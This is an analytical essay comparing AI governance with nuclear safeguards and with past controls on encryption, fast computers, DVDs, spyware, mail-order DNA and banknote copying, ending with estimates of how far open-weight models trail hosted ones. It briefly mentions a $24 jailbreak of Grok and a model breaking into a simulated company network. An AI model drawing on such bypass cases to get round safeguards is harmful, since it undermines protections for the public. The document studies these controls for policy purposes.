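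A country could take nuclear material all at once or a little at a time. Someone who removed 700 grams a month would have more than eight kilograms after a year, although no single month's loss would look alarming. The yearly balance should reveal this gradual loss. More frequent visits are meant to catch a sudden theft before anyone can make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

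A plant's operator might falsify its records, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another site for the inspection. The IAEA therefore seals containers and leaves cameras running between visits. In 2025 this work involved nearly 3,000 inspections and other on-site checks, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

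Even with nuclear material, inspectors at a large plant can't rely on the accounts alone. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The thresholds are also disputed. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that they are not the smallest amounts that could make a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. A report hosted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center repeats a proposal to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current levels, which would lower the plutonium threshold to one kilogram.

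### Secrecy failed early

The United States first tried to stop other countries from getting the bomb by keeping its design secret. In 1949, an American intelligence report predicted that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in 1950 at the earliest and would most likely have one by the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested one a few months after the report circulated. Spies had helped the Soviet Union, but other countries later built bombs with less help from spies.

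In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment. The laboratory asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published information. They rejected the simplest type as too easy and chose a harder design that used plutonium. Within about three years, they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered workable.

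A 1979 court case involved the much more complicated hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how the weapon worked. Its author, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government persuaded a judge to block publication, but dropped the case six months later after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The magazine then ran the article.

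Secrecy still helps, because governments protect many details of weapon design and a country without them needs more time and more tests. But even with a design, the Livermore physicists were far from a bomb because they had no plutonium.

### How the number stayed at nine

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the grant-making organisation Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that most countries capable of building a bomb weighed the benefits against the drawbacks and decided not to. About two dozen still keep some of the necessary technology in case they change their minds.

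The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Robichaud compares to a white picket fence, did little by itself at first. Members that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology, and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. France, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, and the treaty had no effective way to verify compliance.

India's nuclear test in 1974 prompted the major powers to do more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Exporters drew up a list of equipment and materials that a country could buy only if it accepted IAEA inspections, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. The United States repeated its promises to defend allies that gave up the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Countries that cheated risked sanctions or military attack. Israel bombed reactors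 in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

Robichaud suspects that a shared norm against acquiring the bomb mattered even more. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a treaty that banned nuclear weapons from the region, which helped reassure each country that its neighbours weren't building any. After India's test, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads.

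It is hard to tell how much each measure contributed. A country's decision not to build a bomb depended partly on the cost, which the controls raised, and on the benefit, which an American security guarantee reduced. Robichaud treats these measures as reinforcing one another, which seems right, but he also accepts that a patient cheat will probably succeed.

The hardest case for supplier controls is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in making centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took the designs back to Pakistan and helped it build a bomb. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and middlemen in several countries to evade export rules.

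Libya bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from Khan's network, but it never got an enrichment plant working. In 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme soon afterwards. Iran, another customer, did build working plants. The network got around the controls on knowledge and many of the controls on parts, but its customers still needed years and a large industrial effort, and in that time other governments could find out and intervene.

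Most of what kept the number of nuclear-armed states at nine worked by influencing governments. A security guarantee or the threat of sanctions can sway a prime minister, but neither would have swayed Aum Shinrikyo. Terrorist groups have no nuclear bombs mainly because fissile material is hard to get. Robichaud's explanation is therefore encouraging about whether states will show restraint with AI, but much less reassuring about small groups.

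### Chips as centrifuges

One argument for treating chips as AI's scarce input is that few companies can make them. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. By contrast, many countries were planning or building plants that could make fuel for a bomb by the 1960s, so the supply of advanced chips may be easier to control than the supply of enriched uranium was then. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that chips and nuclear material are both finite physical inputs that a developer can't do without. Robichaud considers computing power the most likely limiting factor for AI.

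AI Frontiers replies that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, because nuclear technology depends on raw materials found in only a few places. However, the ability to enrich uranium is scarce, while the ore isn't especially rare. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about as much uranium-235 as one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium.

An AI chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Chips and centrifuges are both reusable machines that are hard to make, and both turn a cheap input into a valuable product. The closest counterpart of enriched uranium is the file of trained model weights, which contains the result of the expensive computing.

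This supports restricting chips, since supplier rules did make centrifuges harder to get. But such rules don't cover the product itself. The IAEA tracks enriched uranium after it leaves the plant, and a kilogram that goes to one customer can't also go to another, whereas a weights file can be copied to a million people. Khan's customers received drawings and then had to build a factory, while someone who downloads a model already has the finished product and needs only the hardware to run it.

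AI Frontiers has other objections to relying on chips. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China despite export controls, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better training methods can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. It concludes that export controls give the country imposing them an advantage until others catch up. Nuclear supplier controls often only delayed a capability too, but a delay of decades gave diplomats time to change governments' minds.

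### Seeing and measuring the work

Inspectors can find large AI training sites because they use a lot of electricity and cooling, and Robichaud points out that the server clusters can be located and observed. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, note that inspectors can expose secret nuclear activity from tiny traces of nuclear material, but a secret training run leaves no such residue.

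Even nuclear sites can be hidden. The basic inspection agreement covers what a country declares, and in the 1990s the IAEA learned that Iraq, Romania and North Korea had hidden some of their work. It then introduced stricter rules, but these apply only to countries that accept them. According to an EU statement, the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries remains in peaceful use, and it is still evaluating another 63 that have accepted the stricter rules.

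Inspectors can lose track of nuclear material when a government stops cooperating, as has happened in Iran. Before the June 2025 attacks, they visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA has been unable to verify the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium for more than a year. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants is. Inspectors had planned to visit that plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

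An AI inspectorate would need the same cooperation and more information. If uranium stays sealed in its container, inspectors know it isn't going into a bomb, but a chip that stays in its data centre could be predicting the weather or training a model to write exploits. The amount of training also depends on how long the chips run. For example, 1,000 chips running for 1,000 days can do roughly as much computing as 10,000 similar chips running for 100 days. Inspectors would therefore have to know how many chips a company owned and what those chips had been doing for the past three years.

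They would also need a threshold that keeps changing. The IAEA still uses the thresholds for enriched uranium that it published in 1980. Critics want lower ones, but those would also be fixed, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. Suppose a government decided to inspect anyone with 10,000 advanced chips because it took that many to train a model with some dangerous ability. If better methods and hardware cut the requirement by two thirds each year, 370 chips would be enough after three years and about 40 after five. Toner's imaginary bomb illustrates the same problem. The problem is less serious if the government only wants to restrict the most advanced models, because it can raise the limit as the leading developers buy more chips.

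### Civil and military use

Klyman and Piliero think nuclear controls work better partly because nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use. A country can run a power station without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that depend on this distinction. They argue that AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

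The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less sharp than it sounds. Many power stations need enriched uranium, and the machines that enrich it to 5% can also enrich it to the 90% used in weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries run their own enrichment plants, so a government can come very close to a bomb without breaking the rules. Inspectors can still measure the enrichment of a sample and ask why a country with a few power stations needs uranium at 60%.

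AI developers test models for dangerous abilities, but no single measurement serves this purpose. A model that scores highly on a virology test may be useful to a vaccine laboratory, a terrorist or both. Inspectors could record that a model had crossed an agreed score, but they couldn't tell from the score what anyone meant to do with the model.

The difference in usefulness also affects how willing countries are to go without each technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and a country that gives up enrichment can buy its fuel abroad. Giving up advanced AI would deprive a country of something that many of its businesses and public services want to use every day.

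### Who has to agree, and on what danger

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious. No AI disaster has done the same for AI, and governments and companies still disagree about how serious the danger is. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. That judgement is dated, at least for cyberattacks, now that a model has broken into AISI's simulated company network.

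Robichaud compares AI with nuclear physics in the 1930s, when scientists could see that the field might be dangerous but nobody knew what form the danger would take. He takes some comfort from how slowly nuclear rules developed. They took about 30 years to become strong, mainly after shocks such as India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. But if AI capabilities get cheaper within a few years, a similar process would be too slow.

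*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) found that past attempts to limit weapons succeeded most often when the weapons weren't especially valuable. Most countries condemn chemical weapons and have given them up, but the nuclear powers have kept their far more destructive bombs. Lamberth and Scharre also found that limits work better when the rules are clear, countries can check each other's compliance, and only a few countries have to agree. They think a complete ban on military AI is unworkable, but that countries might restrict some uses and verify compliance partly through controls on computing hardware.

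One of the more promising conditions for restricting AI is that few countries lead in it. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China together control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, but both wanted fewer countries to have the bomb, and they could often agree on a limit and then persuade others to join.

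Inside those countries, though, the important developers are companies. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Licensing could still work, since private companies run many nuclear power stations. The number of sites isn't necessarily too large either. In 2024, the IAEA carried out checks at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. There are far fewer large training sites, so a regulator could manage those, but it couldn't inspect every office or bedroom with a computer that can run a model.

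### What an older version is worth

AI Frontiers also objects that the value of nuclear weapons is close to all or nothing. Having even one crude bomb greatly changes a country's position in the world. AI is more like an engine or an aircraft carrier, in that a better one is worth more but an old one is still useful. Controls that keep a country from having the best model therefore leave it with most of the benefits of AI, including military ones.

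A rival government with last year's AI model is at a disadvantage, though not powerless, so even a modest delay may benefit the country that imposes it. Keeping a country one step behind in its nuclear programme is much less useful once it has a working bomb.

For terrorism, the objection is weaker because, as Toner argues, an attacker needs only a model that is good enough. A model slightly below that threshold may not help them, and one far above it may add little. The threshold isn't exact, because a more skilled group needs less help. But it is similar enough to the nuclear case that the first adequate model to become freely available matters more than all the better ones that follow.

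### Training models and running them

The comparison with nuclear technology works reasonably well for training the most capable models. Developers need large numbers of scarce machines, most of which are in two countries, and they keep them in places inspectors can find. A government could license these developers, require them to report large training runs, and send inspectors. Such a system would be weaker than the nuclear one because inspectors couldn't tell a dangerous run from a harmless one by counting chips, governments would often have to revise the definition of a large run, and they haven't yet agreed on what they are trying to prevent.

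A system like this could delay new developers in reaching the frontier, possibly by years if the supply of chips stayed concentrated. It couldn't permanently keep them from reaching a fixed level of ability, because the number of chips needed for that level would keep falling. It also wouldn't stop a licensed developer from training a model legally and then publishing it.

The comparison works differently for running an existing model, where it depends on who has the weights. The provider of a hosted model is something like the operator of a nuclear plant. A regulator could license the provider, inspect its security and fine it for serving customers it should have refused. Nuclear licensing is a useful precedent here, even though electricity is a much safer product than a model's answers. But the rules would affect only people who used that provider.

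Once a model's weights are public, almost none of the conditions that help restrict nuclear technology apply. Anyone can copy the weights for free, the computers that run them are also used for gaming and film editing, and millions of people could use them. Klyman and Piliero think governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, but that stopping a finished model from spreading is next to impossible. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, similarly write that when people can run a capable model on their own hardware, nobody can detect misuse, enforce safeguards or verify what the model is for, and that checks modelled on nuclear safeguards are no longer enough.

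Pan and Cheng overstate how far this had gone in 2025. The largest open-weight models still need multiple data-centre chips, so an inspector might find some of the people running them, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can ask who its customers are. A regulator therefore has something to inspect until models with the same ability run on smaller machines. But it could never account for every copy of a published model, because nobody knows how many exist. The IAEA can't find Iran's highly enriched uranium either, but it knows that it is looking for 440.9 kilograms.

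## What past restrictions on widely available technology achieved

Nuclear controls are a poor guide to restricting things that anyone can copy or buy in a shop, because plutonium is hard to make and impossible to copy. Governments and companies have tried to restrict such widely available things, including encryption software, fast computers, films, hacking tools, made-to-order DNA and pictures of banknotes. Some of those restrictions collapsed within a few years, while others have lasted for decades but haven't stopped anyone determined to get around them.

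### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, nearly all its customers were governments, and the United States classed encryption products as munitions. Exporters needed a licence naming the product and the buyer, and getting one could take months. IBM and university researchers brought strong encryption into public view in the 1970s, and *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces what happened next.

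The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on publishing encryption research. An expert committee recommended only that authors send the agency their papers voluntarily. The government then realised that it could still control encryption products through export rules. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and separate versions for home and export were expensive, so many companies sold everybody one version weak enough to export. Although no law limited the encryption Americans could use, the export rules had much the same effect.

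Netscape made two versions of its web browser. The boxed version, sold in North America, could use 128-bit keys. The downloadable version had much weaker encryption because foreigners could get it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that far more Americans used the weak version than the strong one, because downloading it was easier.

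A key's length determines how many possibilities an attacker has to try, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1992, the government agreed to speed up export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possibilities. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found such a key in eight days with one $83,000 computer, which could have tried every possibility in 15 days. Trying every 56-bit key would have taken the same computer about 2,700 years.

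Export rules for companies' products did little to stop PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free email encryption program written by Philip Zimmermann. PGP used keys far longer than the rules allowed, and it spread over the internet from 1991. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT's university press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government didn't challenge the book, although its rules required a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. Protesters also printed encryption code on a T-shirt, which is shown in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

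In 1993 the US government tried to replace the existing encryption standard with a system called Clipper. Its 80-bit keys were stronger, but federal agencies would hold copies so that the government could read the messages. Few people wanted it. The government next offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways to recover the keys. By the time it relaxed the 56-bit rules in September 1998, customers wanted 128-bit keys. Two months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had used a purpose-built machine to crack a 56-bit key in less than three days.

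The rules also faced a challenge in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method and asked whether he could publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence even for his academic paper, though it later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Officials could refuse any licence they considered contrary to national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

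Bernstein's case left no binding appeal ruling that the US constitution protects computer code as speech, though people often cite it as proof of this. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeal court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before they did. Bernstein challenged the new rules too and lost in 2003, when a judge decided that he had no standing to sue. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for challenging a licensing system for model weights than its reputation suggests.

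The government had announced in September 1999 that it would relax its export controls, and the new rules of January 2000 let companies export most ordinary products after a single review, whatever the key length. Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the change. Online commerce needed strong encryption, and programmers around the world were writing free software that no single company controlled. The American military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial products with good security, and a bill to loosen the rules had passed five congressional committees.

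Under the restrictions that survived, companies still needed permission for many sales to foreign governments and for sales of products that protect large communications networks. These sales are much easier to control than a program that anyone can download, because they involve few customers and the seller can identify them.

### Computers above a set speed

The United States also restricted sales of fast computers to countries that might use them to develop weapons. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In January 1996 a company needed a licence to sell a civilian customer in Russia, China or India a computer faster than 7,000 MTOPS. The limit for military customers was 2,000.

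The government kept raising the limit as ordinary computers caught up with it. In August 1999, it raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS (Federal Register, 1999). That year, Apple advertised a new desktop computer by boasting that the government classed it as a weapon. A year later, the limit was 28,000 for both civilian and military customers. In January 2002, the president raised it from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.) The new limit was 27 times the civilian limit of six years earlier.

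A computer slightly above the civilian limit in January 1996 became free to export about three and a half years later, while one slightly above the limit in August 2000 did so in less than a year and a half.

*Export Controls* (GAO, 2000) describes another weakness of speed limits on individual machines, which is that buyers could link many slower computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. One Indian computing facility advertised its own clusters even though it was on an American list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes. GAO called the controls ineffective. It also criticised the president's reasons for raising the limits, because his reports to Congress didn't address clusters or explain how other countries' use of faster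 machines would affect American security.

The export licences probably delayed some buyers who wanted a fast machine that worked straight out of the box, so "ineffective" may be too harsh. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run. Without a manufacturer's software, its operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data around by hand. GAO's earlier testimony, *Export Controls*, suggested that in 1998 Russia, China and India couldn't freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other foreign suppliers, and that their own computers had limited capabilities. Nobody knows how much the delay mattered. A 1998 study that the Defense Department relied on concluded that neither the researchers nor the government had enough information to say which countries could make good use of such computers.

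In *High Performance Computers* (2001), the Commerce Department committed to reviewing the limits every six months so that they wouldn't cover mass-market machines. A moving limit suits what Toner calls a frontier target, but it can't keep any particular calculation out of reach for long.

### Films on disc and films by subscription

When film studios began selling DVDs in the 1990s, they encrypted the discs. DVD player manufacturers received the keys on condition that their players wouldn't let people copy films. The system used 40-bit keys, the length that American export rules favoured.

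In 1999 a group of programmers that included a Norwegian 15-year-old, Jon Lech Johansen, extracted a key from a software DVD player whose maker hadn't hidden it properly. They published DeCSS, a program that could decrypt films on DVD. The studios could leave that key off future discs, but they couldn't change the discs people already owned, and other programmers soon worked out more of the keys. American courts ordered a hacker magazine to remove DeCSS and its links to other copies, but the program stayed easy to find. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003.

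The law still had some effect. In 2004 an American court stopped 321 Studios from selling DVD-copying software, and the company closed. Copying a DVD became harder for people who bought their software in shops, though anyone who searched online could still do it.

A streaming service has far more control. It checks each customer's account, sends the device a temporary key, and can change its encryption or withdraw a film at any time. In 2023 Netflix began making many American households pay extra for sharing a password, which no DVD manufacturer could have done with a disc. Even so, pirates record streamed films and post them online, often within hours, and the company can't control those copies.

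Hosting an AI model protects it from copying better than streaming protects a film, because a viewer has to receive the whole film to watch it, while someone who asks a model a question receives only the answer.

### Hacking tools

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export rules, agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". Companies such as Hacking Team in Italy had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The new rules covered software for creating, delivering and controlling such programs, along with the technical knowledge needed to develop them.

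Security researchers need much of the same software and knowledge. If a researcher in Texas found a flaw in a German company's product and wrote a working exploit to prove it, sending the exploit to the company might require an export licence, and the flaw would stay unfixed while the researcher waited. When the United States published draft rules in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a hacking contest in Japan where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

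The American government shelved its draft and asked the other members to renegotiate. Most of the evidence of harm came from companies that would have had to apply for the licences, but the drafting mistake was real, and in December 2017 the members corrected it by exempting the disclosure of vulnerabilities and the response to cyberattacks.

The rules did give governments some power over spyware companies. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. German prosecutors investigated the makers of another program, FinFisher, for exporting it without a licence, and the business became insolvent in 2022. But governments that wanted spyware could buy it elsewhere. With the Israeli government's approval, NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware from Israel, which isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

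Developers who restrict AI models' cybersecurity skills face the same problem of defining what to restrict. But a company that hosts a model can correct its mistakes much sooner than the Wassenaar countries, which took four years to add two exemptions.

### DNA to order

Biologists can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company that makes and ships it. Many large suppliers compare each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is. Several formed a consortium in 2009 to agree on common standards. Shevlane sees this as a forerunner of structured access, since the supplier decides what its equipment will make and for whom.

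Screening applies to a continuing service, but customers can still evade it. It has been largely voluntary, so a customer can look for a company that doesn't screen, or split a suspicious order among several companies. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at MIT tested the system by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Screening was supposed to catch such orders, but 36 of the 38 suppliers sent the fragments. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and assembling a working virus takes considerable skill.

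If someone finds a way to disguise a sequence, suppliers can at least update their screening software before the next order arrives.

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the customer does not have to order it from a supplier. These machines have mostly produced short pieces that the user has to join together, but they are improving. Shevlane mentions calls for manufacturers to build in locks that limit what the machines can make. There are few manufacturers, and the machines need regular supplies of specialised chemicals, so a company could refuse to supply anyone who had tampered with the lock. Such locks would probably work better than those on DVD players, because a synthesiser is useless without chemicals. They would not affect machines already sold without locks that run on chemicals available elsewhere.

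### Pictures of banknotes

Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes. Some detect a pattern of small circles that central banks print on their notes. In 2004 Adobe confirmed that Photoshop contained code, supplied by a group of central banks, that detected images of currency.

Users soon posted ways around Photoshop's block on banknote images, and others could avoid it by editing the image in a different program. Professional counterfeiters with printing presses had never needed Photoshop. The system stops casual attempts, such as someone trying to copy a twenty-dollar bill on the office copier out of curiosity.

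The block on copying banknotes has lasted more than 20 years because it costs little, a small number of manufacturers cooperate, and honest customers rarely want to copy one. Its effect on counterfeiting is hard to measure because nobody can count the people who saw an error message and gave up. The refusals that remain in an open-weight model are a similar deterrent.

### How the restrictions compare

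Each restriction in the table has separate grades for casual and determined users. Streaming has its own row because it moved the control from discs to a service.

| Technology | Where the control sat | Casual users | Determined users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Exports by American companies | Delay, probably of several years in the 1990s | Almost no effect once PGP was online |
| Fast computers | Exports of single machines | Delay, of less than four years for a given speed | Shorter delay for buyers who could build clusters |
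| Films on DVD | Keys in licensed players | Deter | No effect after 1999 |
| Streamed films | The provider's service | Deny use of the service without an account; deter copying | Slight delay before copies appear |
| Intrusion software | Exports by spyware makers | Deter | Delay for some governments, until they found another supplier |
| Made-to-order DNA | Companies that synthesise it | Deny, where suppliers screen well | Delay at best |
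| Copies of banknotes | Copiers and image software | Deter | No effect |

The most durable controls in the table apply to a service that people have to keep using, to equipment from a few cooperative manufacturers, or, in the case of uranium, to a scarce material. Controls on PGP and DeCSS failed almost immediately because both were files that people had already copied.

The computer limits don't fit this pattern well. A handful of companies made the fastest processors, which should have made exports easy to control. But they sold similar processors to millions of ordinary customers, and anyone could combine those into something faster than the limit allowed. For export limits to work, a product needs few manufacturers, and the restricted version also has to differ from the one sold in shops in a way that buyers can't easily undo.

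Encryption is a different kind of exception. PGP was available to anyone with an internet connection from 1991, but most people went on using weak encryption or none, because they used whatever came with their browser or email program, which export rules still controlled. Publishing a file ends the restriction for people who look for it, but may make no noticeable difference to everyone else for years.

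A law can also target what someone does with published information. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Her first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime. It left the instructions online but let prosecutors charge someone who emailed them to a would-be bomber.

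How useful these precedents are for AI depends on who has to be kept out. Banknote detection can do some good by stopping most people most of the time, because each person who gives up is one less counterfeiter. Restricting AI tools that make fake sexual images of classmates can help in the same way, since many of the people who misuse them wouldn't try very hard to get around a restriction. But one determined person is enough to release a pandemic virus, and none of these restrictions reliably stopped determined people.

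### Which restrictions people remember

A teenager breaking the film industry's encryption makes a better story than a photocopier printing a blank page instead of copying a banknote, so people who argue about AI hear a lot about PGP and DVDs and very little about banknotes. These six cases are also a biased sample because they all involve technology that had spread widely or was about to. We can learn little from them about restrictions that kept something from spreading in the first place.

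The bias can also make a restriction look more effective than it was. If no one has made a pandemic virus from mail-order DNA, the screening may have worked, or perhaps nobody capable has tried. The MIT test gives some reason to suspect the latter.

A control can also be useful even if it eventually ends. An export limit that lasts only three years may be worthwhile if those are the years that matter. The people who ran the encryption controls understood this. According to the National Research Council, senior intelligence officials knew that they would eventually lose much of their ability to read foreign messages, and they wanted to delay that loss.

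### What the encryption controls delayed

Diffie and Landau, who opposed export controls on encryption, conclude that the controls succeeded for 40 of their 50 years. For much of that time, few businesses wanted encryption, so the controls had little trade to restrict and cost American companies almost nothing. The 1990s are a better test because by then people had a reason to want strong encryption and could find it online.

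The National Research Council found in 1996 that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption around the world. American companies accounted for more than half of global sales of information technology, and few foreign competitors offered programs with encryption built in. Critics cited a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but most of the foreign ones were separate programs that people had to install and learn to use, and many were poorly designed, including a British product that accepted a single-character key.

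The effect of the export controls is hard to separate from public indifference. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where they were free to use any kind. But the controls had also weakened the products Americans could buy, which may partly explain the low use there.

Without the controls, strong encryption would most likely have become standard in everyday software several years earlier. The controls didn't keep it from major powers, which designed their own systems, or from anyone willing to install PGP.

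This limited delay was useful to the NSA because the agency collected messages in bulk. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether to record a message. Encrypted messages stand out when there are only a few, but when most messages are encrypted, even weak encryption fills the agency's disks with material that it can't quickly sort. The NSA could therefore benefit from the controls even while thousands of hobbyists used PGP. A government that wants to keep terrorists from using an AI model to design a virus can't accept thousands of people getting around its controls.

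The government also adapted while the controls were in place. A 1994 law let it require phone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks. Intelligence agencies learned to rely on traffic analysis, which reveals who is communicating with whom even when the messages are unreadable. When a senator called for new controls on encryption after the attacks of 11 September 2001, neither the Bush administration nor his colleagues joined him, and he gave up within weeks.

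Outsiders can't judge how much intelligence the delay produced, because most of it is secret. The National Research Council's panel was better placed to judge, because 13 of its 16 members had security clearances and many had worked in government. The panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended looser export rules.

Some of the harm outlasted the controls. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade encryption. Programmers had added it in the 1990s to comply with the American rules, and the software still supported it.

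## How soon a new capability runs on hardware anyone can get

American export rules held back strong encryption for several years. Estimates of how long anyone can hold back an AI capability range from a few weeks to more than four years, largely because people measure different delays.

After one developer builds a model with a new ability, another may match it but keep its model on its own servers. Someone may then publish the weights of an equally capable model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Later, a model with the same ability may be small enough to run on a home computer. A bank that expects attacks from an organised gang should prepare for the day the weights become public, because a gang can rent servers. The day such a model runs on a home computer matters more for attacks by amateurs working alone.

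### Until another developer catches up

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score just over three months later. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that scored between 155 and 156. Google reached that level two weeks later, and Meta did so in April.

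Hacking skills spread among the leading companies just as quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes some of the largest jumps the institute has ever recorded, which came in April 2026 from both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

One company's restrictions therefore gain very little time unless its closest rivals restrict their models too. The companies kept the weights of all these models private, so they still controlled access to the abilities. Those controls can be weak, as FAR.AI showed by jailbreaking Grok for $24. Release dates also don't reliably show who had an ability first, since a company may use a model internally for months before selling it.

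### Until someone publishes the weights

Epoch's latest general estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that model.

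The result depends on what "significantly" means. ECI scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open-weight model as level with an older hosted one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous rule. If Epoch had instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the hosted model's, the average lag would have been six months.

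Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, shows how the two rules differ. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old. Kimi K2.6 hadn't caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the stricter rule, but it might have under the generous one, because the two scores are well within each other's margin of error.

Epoch warns that the real gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. Companies that host their models also don't always release their best ones, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results.

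The forum post *How far behind are open models* tried to measure the effect of private tests. Across 17 tests, it measured how long open-weight models took to match a score after a hosted model first reached it. The gap was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The post speculates that the gap is even larger in real work, because the biggest companies learn more from paying customers and worry less about test scores.

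Some errors could exaggerate the gap. People who run private tests often use independent hosts for Chinese open-weight models so that the developer never sees the questions. A host that sets a model up badly will lower its score. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics test, which may have raised its models' scores.

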